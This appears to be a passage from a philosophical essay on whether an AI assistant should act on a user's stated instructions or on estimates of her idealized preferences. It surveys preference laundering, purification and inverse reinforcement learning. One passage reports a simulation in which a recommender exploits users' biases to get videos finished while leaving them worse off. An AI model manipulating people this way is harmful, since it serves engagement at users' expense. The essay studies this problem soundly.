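Prediction uncertainty means not knowing what a given idealization procedure would yield for this person. If Ana knew the closure rates and had a calm week to think, she would choose some sum, and the assistant's estimate of 2,000 may be wrong. If her choice would depend partly on chance events during the week, the fact may be a spread of likely sums instead of a single one, but an estimate of that spread can also be accurate or inaccurate. Records of how Ana changed her mind about earlier investments and evidence about people like her would improve the estimate. A discount can then be used in the ordinary way, to correct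 for noise in the estimate.

Procedural uncertainty is not knowing which procedure is right. The assistant might know exactly what Ana would choose under each procedure: 5,000 euros after learning the closure rates, and 2,000 if she also had the calm week. More data about her choices would not settle which answer to aim for, but arguments about the purpose of idealization might. If the purpose is to give her an accurate view of her options, that supports telling her the closure rates. Kauppinen's rationale would also support adding the calm week if the week spares people trouble they mind. Ana's own opinion about how she should decide is relevant too, though it could be wrong.

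A discount could then mean dividing the weight between procedures. An assistant that found the two equally plausible might settle on 3,500, which is closer to the 6,000 Ana asked for. But that result depends on the numbers in this example. If the alternative to the calm week were a demand for coherence that led her to give up investing in friends' businesses altogether, the average would be 1,000, further from her instruction than the original estimate. Doubt about the procedure favours actual preferences only to the extent that it includes the possibility that nobody should idealize at all. Suppose the assistant gives that possibility a weight of 20% and the procedures that yield 5,000 and 2,000 a weight of 40% each. The average is then 4,000, of which 1,200 comes from the chance that her instruction was the right target.

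Indeterminacy means there is no fact about what the person would or should want after idealization. Suppose Ana would settle on 1,000 if she met the bankrupt owner before the trial dinner and on 4,500 if she went to the dinner first, and that nothing about her or the world makes either order correct. An assistant could know all of this and still have no answer to what Ana would want on reflection. More data might show that predictions change with the order, but it could not make either answer correct. The average, 2,750, is no more accurate than either figure because there is no correct figure to approximate.

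In such a case, there is no error for a discount to correct. Idealization can still be informative, since Ana ends up below 6,000 in either order. The assistant has grounds to tell her that she is offering more than she would on reflection, but not to name one lower figure as hers. Between 1,000 and 4,500, it could give idealization no weight and let her choose. People might call that a discount too, but better prediction would not shrink it. Ana could narrow the gap herself by resolving always to look at the figures before seeing the friend. She would then be creating a fact about what she wants on reflection, as Carlsmith describes, which the assistant could not have discovered beforehand.

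The assistant may be unable to tell procedural uncertainty from indeterminacy. In both cases it has several figures and no agreed way to choose between them, but only under procedural uncertainty is there a correct choice that a better argument could find. Someone who believes in independent facts about Ana's good will expect a correct choice to exist more often than Carlsmith does. A single confidence score for the 2,000 would not distinguish between these sources of doubt. If the score is low because of prediction uncertainty, the assistant should gather evidence, but if it is low because of indeterminacy, no evidence will raise it.

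Actual preferences can also be indeterminate. If Ana would have said 3,000 had her friend not called that morning, there may be no exact sum she wants even now. Premise 2 therefore needs an argument that the figure in her instruction is more definite than the one she would want on reflection.

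## Laundered and purified preferences

An assistant that aims at what Ana would want on reflection also has to decide which of her wants to count. Suppose she is investing in the restaurant partly to ruin the café across the street, whose owner once humiliated her. The assistant might leave this wish out because it is spiteful. It might also correct the wish because it rests on a mistake, if the café changed hands last year. Removing or correcting preferences before counting them is called preference laundering. People often confuse the two, but removing a wish because it is spiteful has nothing to do with whether Ana is mistaken or how well anyone can predict her.

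The economist John Harsanyi distinguished them in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for him, so something he wants can be bad for him only if it conflicts with his own deeper preferences. Harsanyi called these deeper, idealized preferences "true preferences" and defined them as what the person would want if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

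Harsanyi also excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. In his view, our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. If the man who humiliated Ana still owns the café, and she would want to ruin him even when informed and calm, Harsanyi would exclude her wish however accurately it could be predicted. An assistant that gave the wish little weight on these grounds would be wrong to cite uncertainty as its reason.

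As Fumagalli notes, some philosophers resist such exclusions in a theory of welfare because what is good for a person differs from what is morally good. Revenge might benefit Ana, in which case excluding her desire for it protects the café owner, and the assistant should not present the exclusion as something Ana would want for herself.

### Who decides what to remove

Harsanyi was adding up the preferences of a whole society, where the case for removing some of them is strongest. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. If every preference counts according to its strength, the preferences of a large enough majority could justify driving the minority out. One remedy is to give the minority rights that the sum of preferences cannot override. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering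 preferences*, first published in 1986, considers this retreat to rights premature and proposes cleaning up the preferences first.

Goodin argues that much laundering follows from respecting people's preferences, though it may seem to override them. His reason is that people also have preferences about their preferences. Ana may dislike the part of herself that wants revenge and wish she could stop caring about the café. An assistant that ignored her desire for revenge would then be favoring one of her preferences over another, without imposing its own morals.

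The argument does not apply to someone who enjoys her grudge and doesn't want to lose it. It also assumes that a preference about another preference should take priority over it, and Carlsmith's doubt about giving some of a person's wishes authority over the rest applies here too.

Where people's own preferences don't determine what to remove, whoever does the laundering has to decide and can insert their own values. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to count only personal preferences, about what someone will enjoy herself, and to ignore external preferences, about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Chang replies that it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count. H. L. A. Hart thought that ignoring them would undercount the people who hold them.

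Dworkin's filter would remove both Ana's wish to see her friend succeed and her wish to see the café fail, because he counted affection for particular people as an external preference. Harsanyi's would remove only the spiteful wish, because he counted altruism towards friends and family among a person's own preferences. Both designed their filters for public policy, but an assistant's designer would face the same kind of choice whenever a user's wishes concern other people.

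### The inner rational agent

Correcting errors seems to leave less room for such values, and economists have tried to do it by people's own standards. Economists traditionally measured how well off people are by whether they get what they choose. This works only if choices are consistent, and experiments show that choices often depend on a frame, a feature of the situation that affects choice but not welfare.

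Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe one such experiment. Students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it back. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

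Economists respond to such findings with preference purification. They attribute the inconsistency to errors of reasoning and reconstruct the consistent preferences the person would have had without those errors. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, take as their standard what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

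Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she cannot avoid influencing customers, and they advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers best off. Infante and colleagues add a customer, Joe, who takes cream cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. To find Joe's purified preference, they imagine him with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but with his feelings unchanged. They call this version of Joe SuperReasoner.

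SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He can't deduce from this how much enjoyment his health is worth, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there is a correct formula for weighing the two. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can follow that inclination without any error in reasoning, so he may choose just as Joe does. If we insist that a rational person must rank cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

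Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats each person as an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who wants to pay less but picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake that can be proved by comparing prices. Statistics could similarly show that Ana's belief about how many restaurants close is false. But the weight she gives to her friend's hopes against her own savings is more like the choice between cake and fruit.

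The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification, replied that it does not need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, report his version of the case, in which Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that these facts about a real person show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that Joe can confirm or dispute this account himself.

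In their reply, Infante and colleagues describe Joe in more detail. He values health, but also small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time for keeping resolutions and a time for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. His regret at the mirror shows that the cake was a mistake only if he judges better there than at the counter. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

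This rejoinder is strongest when the two situations are evenly matched. If Joe wanted the cake only at the counter, and regretted it at home, at work and an hour after eating it, Hausman's reading would be much more plausible. But counting situations this way assumes that each deserves the same weight.

### Consistency without an inner agent

The disagreement is partly about what it means to be rational. On a procedural view, a preference is rational if the right kind of reasoning produced it. Purification then seems to need a process inside Joe that could produce his true preferences, and Infante and colleagues doubt that such a process exists. On a structural view, which the philosopher John Broome developed, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she formed them. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing the fruit, he is irrational unless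 he also intends to choose the fruit.

A defender of purification can use the structural view to define Joe's purified preferences without having to find an inner Joe who already has them. They are the preferences of a version of Joe whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ as little as possible from his actual ones.

There may be more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent. Joe could give up the cake or give up his intention to stay healthy, and each is a single change. A defender might reasonably break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people, but that is a judgement about Joe's good that does not come from his preferences.

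Fumagalli likewise denies that informed preferences need an inner agent. His conditions on information and consistency don't specify how a preference must be formed. He thinks critics exaggerate how often such conditions fail to determine what someone would prefer. People who choose A over B, B over C and C over A are often willing to revise those choices once they notice the inconsistency, and economists can ask factual questions to check whether someone understood a choice.

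When a person's valuations still vary with the frame, Fumagalli thinks economists can often set plausible upper and lower bounds. If someone values a mug at $3 in one frame and $7 in another, economists can still conclude that she gains by buying it for $2 and loses by buying it for $8. This is a good defence of informed preferences, but it gives a range instead of the single figure that purification was supposed to produce.

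### The precision fallacy

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that for many people there is no single figure to find. She grants for the sake of argument that rationality requires people to follow expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice. Under this theory, a person must be able to compare any two options and must never rank options in a circle. Infante and colleagues doubted that rationality requires Joe to have a complete ranking, but Thoma's argument works even if it does.

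Suppose, as in her examples, that Ana is looking for a flat. Flat A is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat B is large and tacky, close to nature, with a long commute. Ana wants A after an annoying journey and B after seeing pictures of nature at the estate agent's, though she considers neither experience a good reason for her preference. She may have no exact rate at which she would trade space for travel time. In that case, nothing about her makes A better than B, B better than A, or the two equally good.

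Three other flats lead her in a circle:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium |

If Ana prefers whichever flat is better on more counts, she prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. An estate agent who charged a fee for every change of mind could keep taking her money, which gives her good reason to revise at least one of these preferences but doesn't determine which one.

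Vague desires can cause the same difficulty. Ana wants a tasteful flat. No single small change, such as replacing an ornate door handle, ever seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, but enough of them will. To be consistent, she has to choose one change as the point where the flat becomes tasteful, and her taste may not favour any one point over another.

Thoma's precision fallacy is the inference from "Ana ought to make her preferences precise" to "Ana's welfare can be measured precisely". Rationality may require Ana to make her preferences precise but permit several ways of doing so. Until she does, what is best for her may be indeterminate within some range. Thoma adds that it may remain indeterminate afterwards if Ana picked a ranking arbitrarily and her underlying desires are as vague as before.

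Attitudes to risk can be unsettled in the same way, which matters for the restaurant example. In the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, many people prefer a guaranteed 250 million euros to a gamble that pays 1.25 billion one time in ten, nothing one time in a hundred, and 250 million the rest of the time. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of 1.25 billion to an 11% chance of 250 million. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory. If each choice is treated as a draw from 100 lottery tickets, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. The other 11 offer the same alternatives in both choices, either 250 million on every ticket or 1.25 billion on ten and nothing on one.

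A person can become consistent by taking less risk in the second choice or more in the first. Leonard Savage, who championed the theory, initially made the pair of choices it forbids. He then redescribed the gambles, found that he preferred the safer option in the second choice, and changed that choice. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact determines which way of becoming consistent is truer to the person.

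Economists who purify such choices still have to pick one preference to treat as the person's real one. Thoma says that a prominent method for removing bias from risky choices imposes risk neutrality, and that discussions of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option. The economists' values affect the result much as the launderer's did, but they are harder to notice because the result looks like a measurement.

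### Why a weighted average does not fit

An assistant could commit the same fallacy while trying to be cautious. Suppose it concludes that Ana could settle her preferences between flats A and B in two permissible ways. If she decides that travel time matters most, A scores 10 and B scores 6. If she decides that space and nature matter most, A scores 6 and B scores 9. An assistant that treats this as ordinary uncertainty will assign a probability to each way and recommend the flat with the higher average score. At 50% each, A averages 8 and B averages 7.5, so it recommends A. At 40% for travel time and 60% for space and nature, A averages 7.6 and B averages 7.8, so it recommends B.

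Ana has no real preference between the flats yet, so these probabilities cannot be the chances that she really prefers one or the other. They could be forecasts of which flat she will settle on, but then they would partly depend on the pictures on the estate agent's wall. A different picture could reverse the recommendation without making either flat better for her.

Giving less weight to an estimate of what Ana would want on reflection does not help if that question has no determinate answer, because the estimate then has no error to correct. If Ana says she wants B, it may well be right to do as she says, but her statement is not a more accurate report of a ranking she already had.

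Averaging also creates an exact tipping point. With equal probabilities, A leads by half a point, so a drawback worth slightly more than half a point would make B the better flat. Thoma describes a case where there may be no such point. If D's building has flats of many sizes, the largest is clearly better than C. Expected utility theory requires an exact size at which flats in that building become better than C, but Ana's attitudes may not settle which is better for a whole range of sizes.

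An incomplete ranking allows for this by leaving some pairs of options unranked. On one version, a flat ranks above another only if it does better under every permissible settlement, so A and B are unranked. Suppose flat F is like A but has a damp bedroom, and scores 8 and 4 under the two settlements. It does worse than A under both, so the assistant needs no probabilities to advise against F and leave Ana to choose between A and B. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel build an incomplete ranking from choices that stay the same across frames.

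Sometimes an assistant must act on one answer because it cannot reach Ana. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using inconsistent survey answers. They accept that the doctor may turn the answers into a consistent ranking, as long as she does not claim to have discovered latent preferences in the patient. An assistant could similarly pick a flat for Ana and tell her afterwards that the other flat would have been just as defensible.

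Probabilities are still useful for judging where the permissible range ends. In the restaurant case, the assistant may be fairly sure that no reasonable balance of loyalty and security would have Ana invest more than 4,000 euros, and less sure whether any would have her invest nothing. It can be wrong about these limits, and more evidence about her can improve its estimate, so correcting for error makes sense there. Within the limits, Ana still has to decide. Thoma considers it impractical for economists to ask whole populations to settle their preferences, but an assistant with one user can ask her.

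## Why stated and revealed preferences are uncertain too

According to Premise 2, an assistant's estimate of what Ana would want on reflection is more uncertain than its knowledge of what she says and does. This is nearly always true if taken literally, because the assistant has her message about the 6,000 euros and a list of every transfer she has made. But to infer a revealed preference from that list, such as that Ana wants to invest 4,000 euros, the assistant needs a theory of how her wants lead to her transfers, and it can't get all of that theory from the list.

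The assistant has to interpret her message as well. She may have typed 6,000 because she wants to invest exactly that, or because her friend named the sum and was sitting beside her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that neither what people say nor what they choose is enough to show what they want. People often don't say what they really want, and irrelevant changes in how options are presented affect what they choose. Netflix first relied on viewers' DVD ratings, then found that viewing behaviour served its business better. But in one experiment that Gorman and Armstrong describe, some people clicked on links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have kept causing them that trouble.

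### From choices to wants

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the theory of choice explicit. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as roughly what economists do when they infer preferences from behaviour. The system starts with a record of what a person did in each situation, and its designers assume a model of how people choose. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. The system looks for a reward function that would make the recorded choices likely under the assumed model.

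The simplest model has people always choosing the best option. It copes badly with someone who lends a friend money on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday. Most designers therefore allow for random mistakes. In the usual model, known as Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, better actions are more likely but never certain:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

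The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what she values most. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is very high, she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose friends have asked Ana for a loan ten times and she agreed eight times. If *d* is how much more she values lending than refusing, the model gives:

probability of lending = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × *d*))

To make this probability 0.8, β × *d* must be about 1.39. The record determines only the product, so the inferred strength of her preference depends on the β that the designers assumed. *d* is 1.39 if β is 1, 0.69 if β is 2, and 2.77 if β is 0.5. An assistant that considers Ana careless will infer a strong wish to lend, because a weak one would not have produced this record if she made so many random mistakes.

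If the same wrong β applies to all her choices, the error is mostly harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward function still ranks every course of action correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the inferred values are the true ones multiplied by the ratio of the real β to the assumed one.

The error matters when the assistant compares the result with something it learned another way. Suppose it relies on a remark of Ana's to put the harm to her of paying her rent late at 1, and lending the money would make her late. It would lend the money if it had assumed a β of 1 and refuse if it had assumed a β of 2.

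A β that varies between situations does more damage. Suppose Ana values dinner at a Thai restaurant at 3, dinner at a bistro at 2 and eating at home at 0. She chooses between the restaurants at lunchtime, when she is alert and her β is 2, so she picks the Thai one 88% of the time. She decides whether to go out at all in the evening, when she is tired and her β is 0.5, so she picks the bistro over home only 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer that she values the bistro at 1 instead of 2. If it can book either a certain table at the bistro or a gamble with equal chances of the Thai restaurant and dinner at home, it will choose the gamble, which is worth 1.5, even though Ana would have wanted the bistro.

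Developers interpret stated preferences with the same kind of formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a noisy-choice model with two options. It treats each comparison between two answers as a noisy sign of hidden scores. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, like Ana's among the flats, has no such scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists circles like hers among the ways real comparisons violate the model, and adds that the comparisons may come from people with different tastes. If Ana's partner also uses the assistant, comparisons between pairs of options cannot in general separate his tastes from hers.

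### Opposite motives for the same behaviour

Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the record of that behaviour is perfect. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed this when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a margin. Watching a person in more situations can also narrow the choice, if she acts rationally.

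Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that proviso and found an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. They describe a person using a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows how she would act in every situation, then ask which pairs of *R* and *p* would produce that behaviour.

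Every reward function belongs to some such pair. If Ana's transfers fit a sensible woman who wants security and likes to help her friends, they fit these descriptions equally well:

- She wants to be poor and to see her friends fail, and always does the opposite of what would serve those aims.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing at all, and acts from fixed habits.

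The first of these reverses both the reward function and the planner, giving −*R* and −*p*, and the reversals cancel out. An assistant that knew only her behaviour and assumed nothing about how rational she is could not rule out any of the descriptions. Any policy it followed for her would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

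Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns any program for a pair into a program for Ana's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But adding only a few lines to a program for her behaviour also produces a silly pair, such as the one in which she wants whatever she does. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity doesn't distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite either.

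These results assume a programming language in which the basic steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones, mainly because a sensible description has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to state how much of each bid was bias, for each product and each person, while a description of someone who wants whatever she does would not.

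### What would break the tie

To choose among the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. An observer cannot get these from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that people are at least somewhat rational, which rules out the interpretation in which Ana wants to be poor. Another is that regret is a sign of error. *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own decision. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" gives an observer reason to think she acted against her own wants. If Ana regretted two of her eight loans in that way, the assistant would have reason to treat those two as mistakes.

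One could reply that ordinary people already have this knowledge. Nobody who looked at Ana's bank statements would wonder whether she was trying to become poor. Gorman and Armstrong describe someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. Everyone assumes that he is angry and that his shouting is unpleasant for the person he is shouting at, and the assumption seems too trivial to mention. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's wants and often agree. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour alone.

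Designers may not need to write many of these down. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argues that a rule for extracting human preferences can be simpler than the preferences themselves, because it only has to work for humans. Gorman and Armstrong expect that a full list would still be far too complex to write by hand, and that designers would have to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, but that a system can infer some of their values from others because those values have a rational structure. If Ana cares about her friend, for instance, she probably cares whether he can pay his staff.

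The reply from ordinary knowledge works well against the silly descriptions, because a system trained on a great deal of human writing has presumably absorbed the assumption that people seldom try to ruin themselves. It works less well where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on Allais's puzzle in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. One observer may see Ana's loans as generosity and another as an inability to say no. Both are using ordinary knowledge, and the assistant's figure of 4,000 euros depends on which observer it resembles.

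Opposite preferences can lead to the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. An observer who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but he would first have to know what each part of her thinking referred to.

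A reader of Armstrong's work raised the related objection that even if simplicity can't separate *R* from −*R* on paper, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, replied that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world, and that people instinctively interpret one another in similar ways. If he is right, revealed preferences, like idealized ones, can also be indeterminate. But the poker example counts somewhat against him, since it suggests that facts about how Alice thinks can make one interpretation better than the other.

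### When the model is slightly wrong

Even when shared assumptions rule out the silly descriptions and the assistant has a roughly accurate model of how Ana chooses, researchers disagree about how much the remaining inaccuracy matters.

Skalse and Abate first asked which errors leave the inferred ranking of courses of action intact. Under the noisy-choice model, only a wrong β does, and under the model on which people always choose the best option, no error does. By this standard, even a nearly correct ranking is a failure, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank everything identically. An observer who is even slightly wrong about how much less a person values later rewards than immediate ones,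 or about how actions lead to outcomes, cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

An example with money shows how such a small mistake can do this. If Ana values a euro next year at 90 cents today, she is indifferent to a deal that pays her 90 euros now and costs her 100 next year. She would also be indifferent to a million such deals, so no one can tell from her choices whether she has them. An assistant that thinks she values next year's euro at 91 cents will count each deal as a loss of one euro, and a million of them would outweigh everything else in her finances. Similarly, a reward function can contain large gains and later losses that cancel out only at the person's own discount rate.

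People's wants seem unlikely to contain huge hidden items of this kind. Skalse and Abate say that designers might avoid the result by excluding such reward functions from the start, but the designers would have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true one. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee is missing, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved that a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but they did so using a case in which the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They also identified a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less inclined to choose it once she has begun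 to prefer it. Under this condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the expected error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with 10 people who played a version of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from this flawed play. Its estimate improved as Hong and colleagues moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards their real habits. There was no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible result.

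This is encouraging, but the system had to find only one number, so gains and losses could not cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data, and do not establish how often their condition holds. Ana's wants involve many quantities, including her friendships and her fear of being short of money. Her case seems closer to the one in which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee, although the size of a typical error there is still unknown.

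The more recent *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates two sources of error in a system that learns from people's comparisons. One is having too few comparisons, and the other is having an inexact picture of the situations people were comparing. Asking Ana more questions would reduce the first error, but need not reduce the second if the assistant keeps misunderstanding what she is comparing.

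### Learning the biases

Designers can add known biases to the model of the chooser, as Evans and colleagues did for the diner tempted by doughnuts. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated people to test how exact such a model has to be. Treating a biased person's errors as random noise made inferences about their preferences much worse. But in many cases, identifying the right type of bias was enough, even when its estimated strength was wrong. An assistant that models Ana as giving too much weight to the near future may do fairly well without an exact estimate of how much.

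Learning the biases from behaviour as well would be more convenient. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of the chooser and the reward function in separate steps, and had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a single record of behaviour can't determine both on its own. Learning them requires some outside knowledge, such as a set of tasks where the designers already know what the person wants.

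Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead models people who are still learning what works for them. Suppose Ana refused the last two people who asked her for a loan because her earlier loans had gone badly. A model that assumes her way of choosing is fixed would treat her change of mind as noise and infer that she still rather likes lending.

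A system that learns people's biases can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each user. The chance that a user finished a video depended partly on her preferences and partly on tricks such as cliffhangers. A recommender given information about both and designed to get videos finished got users to the end 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose what each user would most enjoy got them to the end only 46% of the time, but left them better off. The size of the gap depends on the numbers built into the simulation, but the result illustrates how a record of what people watch can be a poor guide to what they enjoy.

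### A difference of degree

The 4,000 euros in Ana's case is therefore already a corrected estimate, because the assistant had to decide which of her transfers expressed what she wanted and which were mistakes. If it counted the loans she made within an hour of a friend's call as mistakes, it might arrive at 2,500. The estimate of 2,000 also assumes that Ana has a calmer week and more information about restaurants, but it starts with the same kind of judgement about what counts as a mistake.

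The extra steps usually add uncertainty, so premise 2 will often be true, but not always, because some corrections make a want easier to identify. Someone's erratic choices of electricity tariff may reveal little about which one she prefers, while an assistant can be almost certain that she would choose the cheapest if she compared prices. The gap in certainty has to be measured for each choice, which includes measuring how well anyone can predict people's revised choices.

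Armstrong has also argued that the different ways of finding out what people want agree mainly because people spend their lives in familiar situations. He compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, cloud cover, wind speed and air pressure are so closely linked there that people could use any one in place of another. In a town with more varied weather, they couldn't. Likewise, in everyday life people tend to choose what they say they want, and to regret it when they don't. A capable AI system could put people in situations with no precedent, and often they would want it to, for example by ending extreme poverty. What they say they want, what they choose, what they regret and what they would want on reflection might then all differ.

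The methods also fail in familiar settings. Some Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, so an observer who inferred their goal from the rules would have been wrong. Most people know when to distrust a witness or a politician, but nobody has written a complete rule for this that a machine could follow. One critic replied to Armstrong that idealized people could study such failures and guard against them. Armstrong thought this useful but insufficient, since idealized people might notice a problem only after it had changed them.

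Ana often buys groceries, so what she says, what she has done and what she would want on reflection will probably agree, and it will hardly matter how the assistant weights them. But she may never have put most of her savings into a friend's business. Her small loans are weak evidence about what she wants in that case, because they fit several possible motives that would lead to different choices about a large investment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar difficulty in predicting AI systems, where the same past behaviour is compatible with different beliefs about how the world works, and these beliefs can lead to different actions when conditions change. In an unfamiliar case, moving from 2,000 towards 4,000 may only replace one uncertain estimate with another.

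## How far people's choices change on reflection, and how well this can be predicted

Whether Ana's assistant should trust its estimate of 2,000 euros depends on how far people's choices move when they reflect and how closely an outsider can predict where they end up. Researchers can at least partly measure both. If people like Ana usually shift by 4,000 euros and the assistant's predictions usually miss by 1,000, its prediction is a better guide than her instruction to what she would want on reflection. If they usually shift by only 500 and the predictions are just as accurate as before, her instruction is the better guide.

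Most experiments measure only one of these quantities, and their subjects were using phones, choosing between gambles or imagining hospital treatment.

### Time on social media

Phone logs make it easy to compare people's behaviour with their plans. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones then logged the time they spent on five social media apps and web browsers. At the start, about 42% wanted no change in their phone use, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

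A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and users usually could not lift them immediately. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the control group, or 16% less. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. Participants also knew their habits fairly well, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%.

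These limits express an actual preference, because participants received no new facts about social media. But choosing a limit the day before removes the temptation of the moment, as most idealization procedures would.

Allcott and colleagues estimated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. They paid another group $2.50 for every hour by which it cut its use. Use fell by 39% during the three weeks of payments and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after the payments ended. Because cutting down now makes it easier to cut down later, permanently removing temptation should reduce use more than the limits alone. Using a model, they estimated that reduction at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how much temptation the limits removed, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried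 made it larger.

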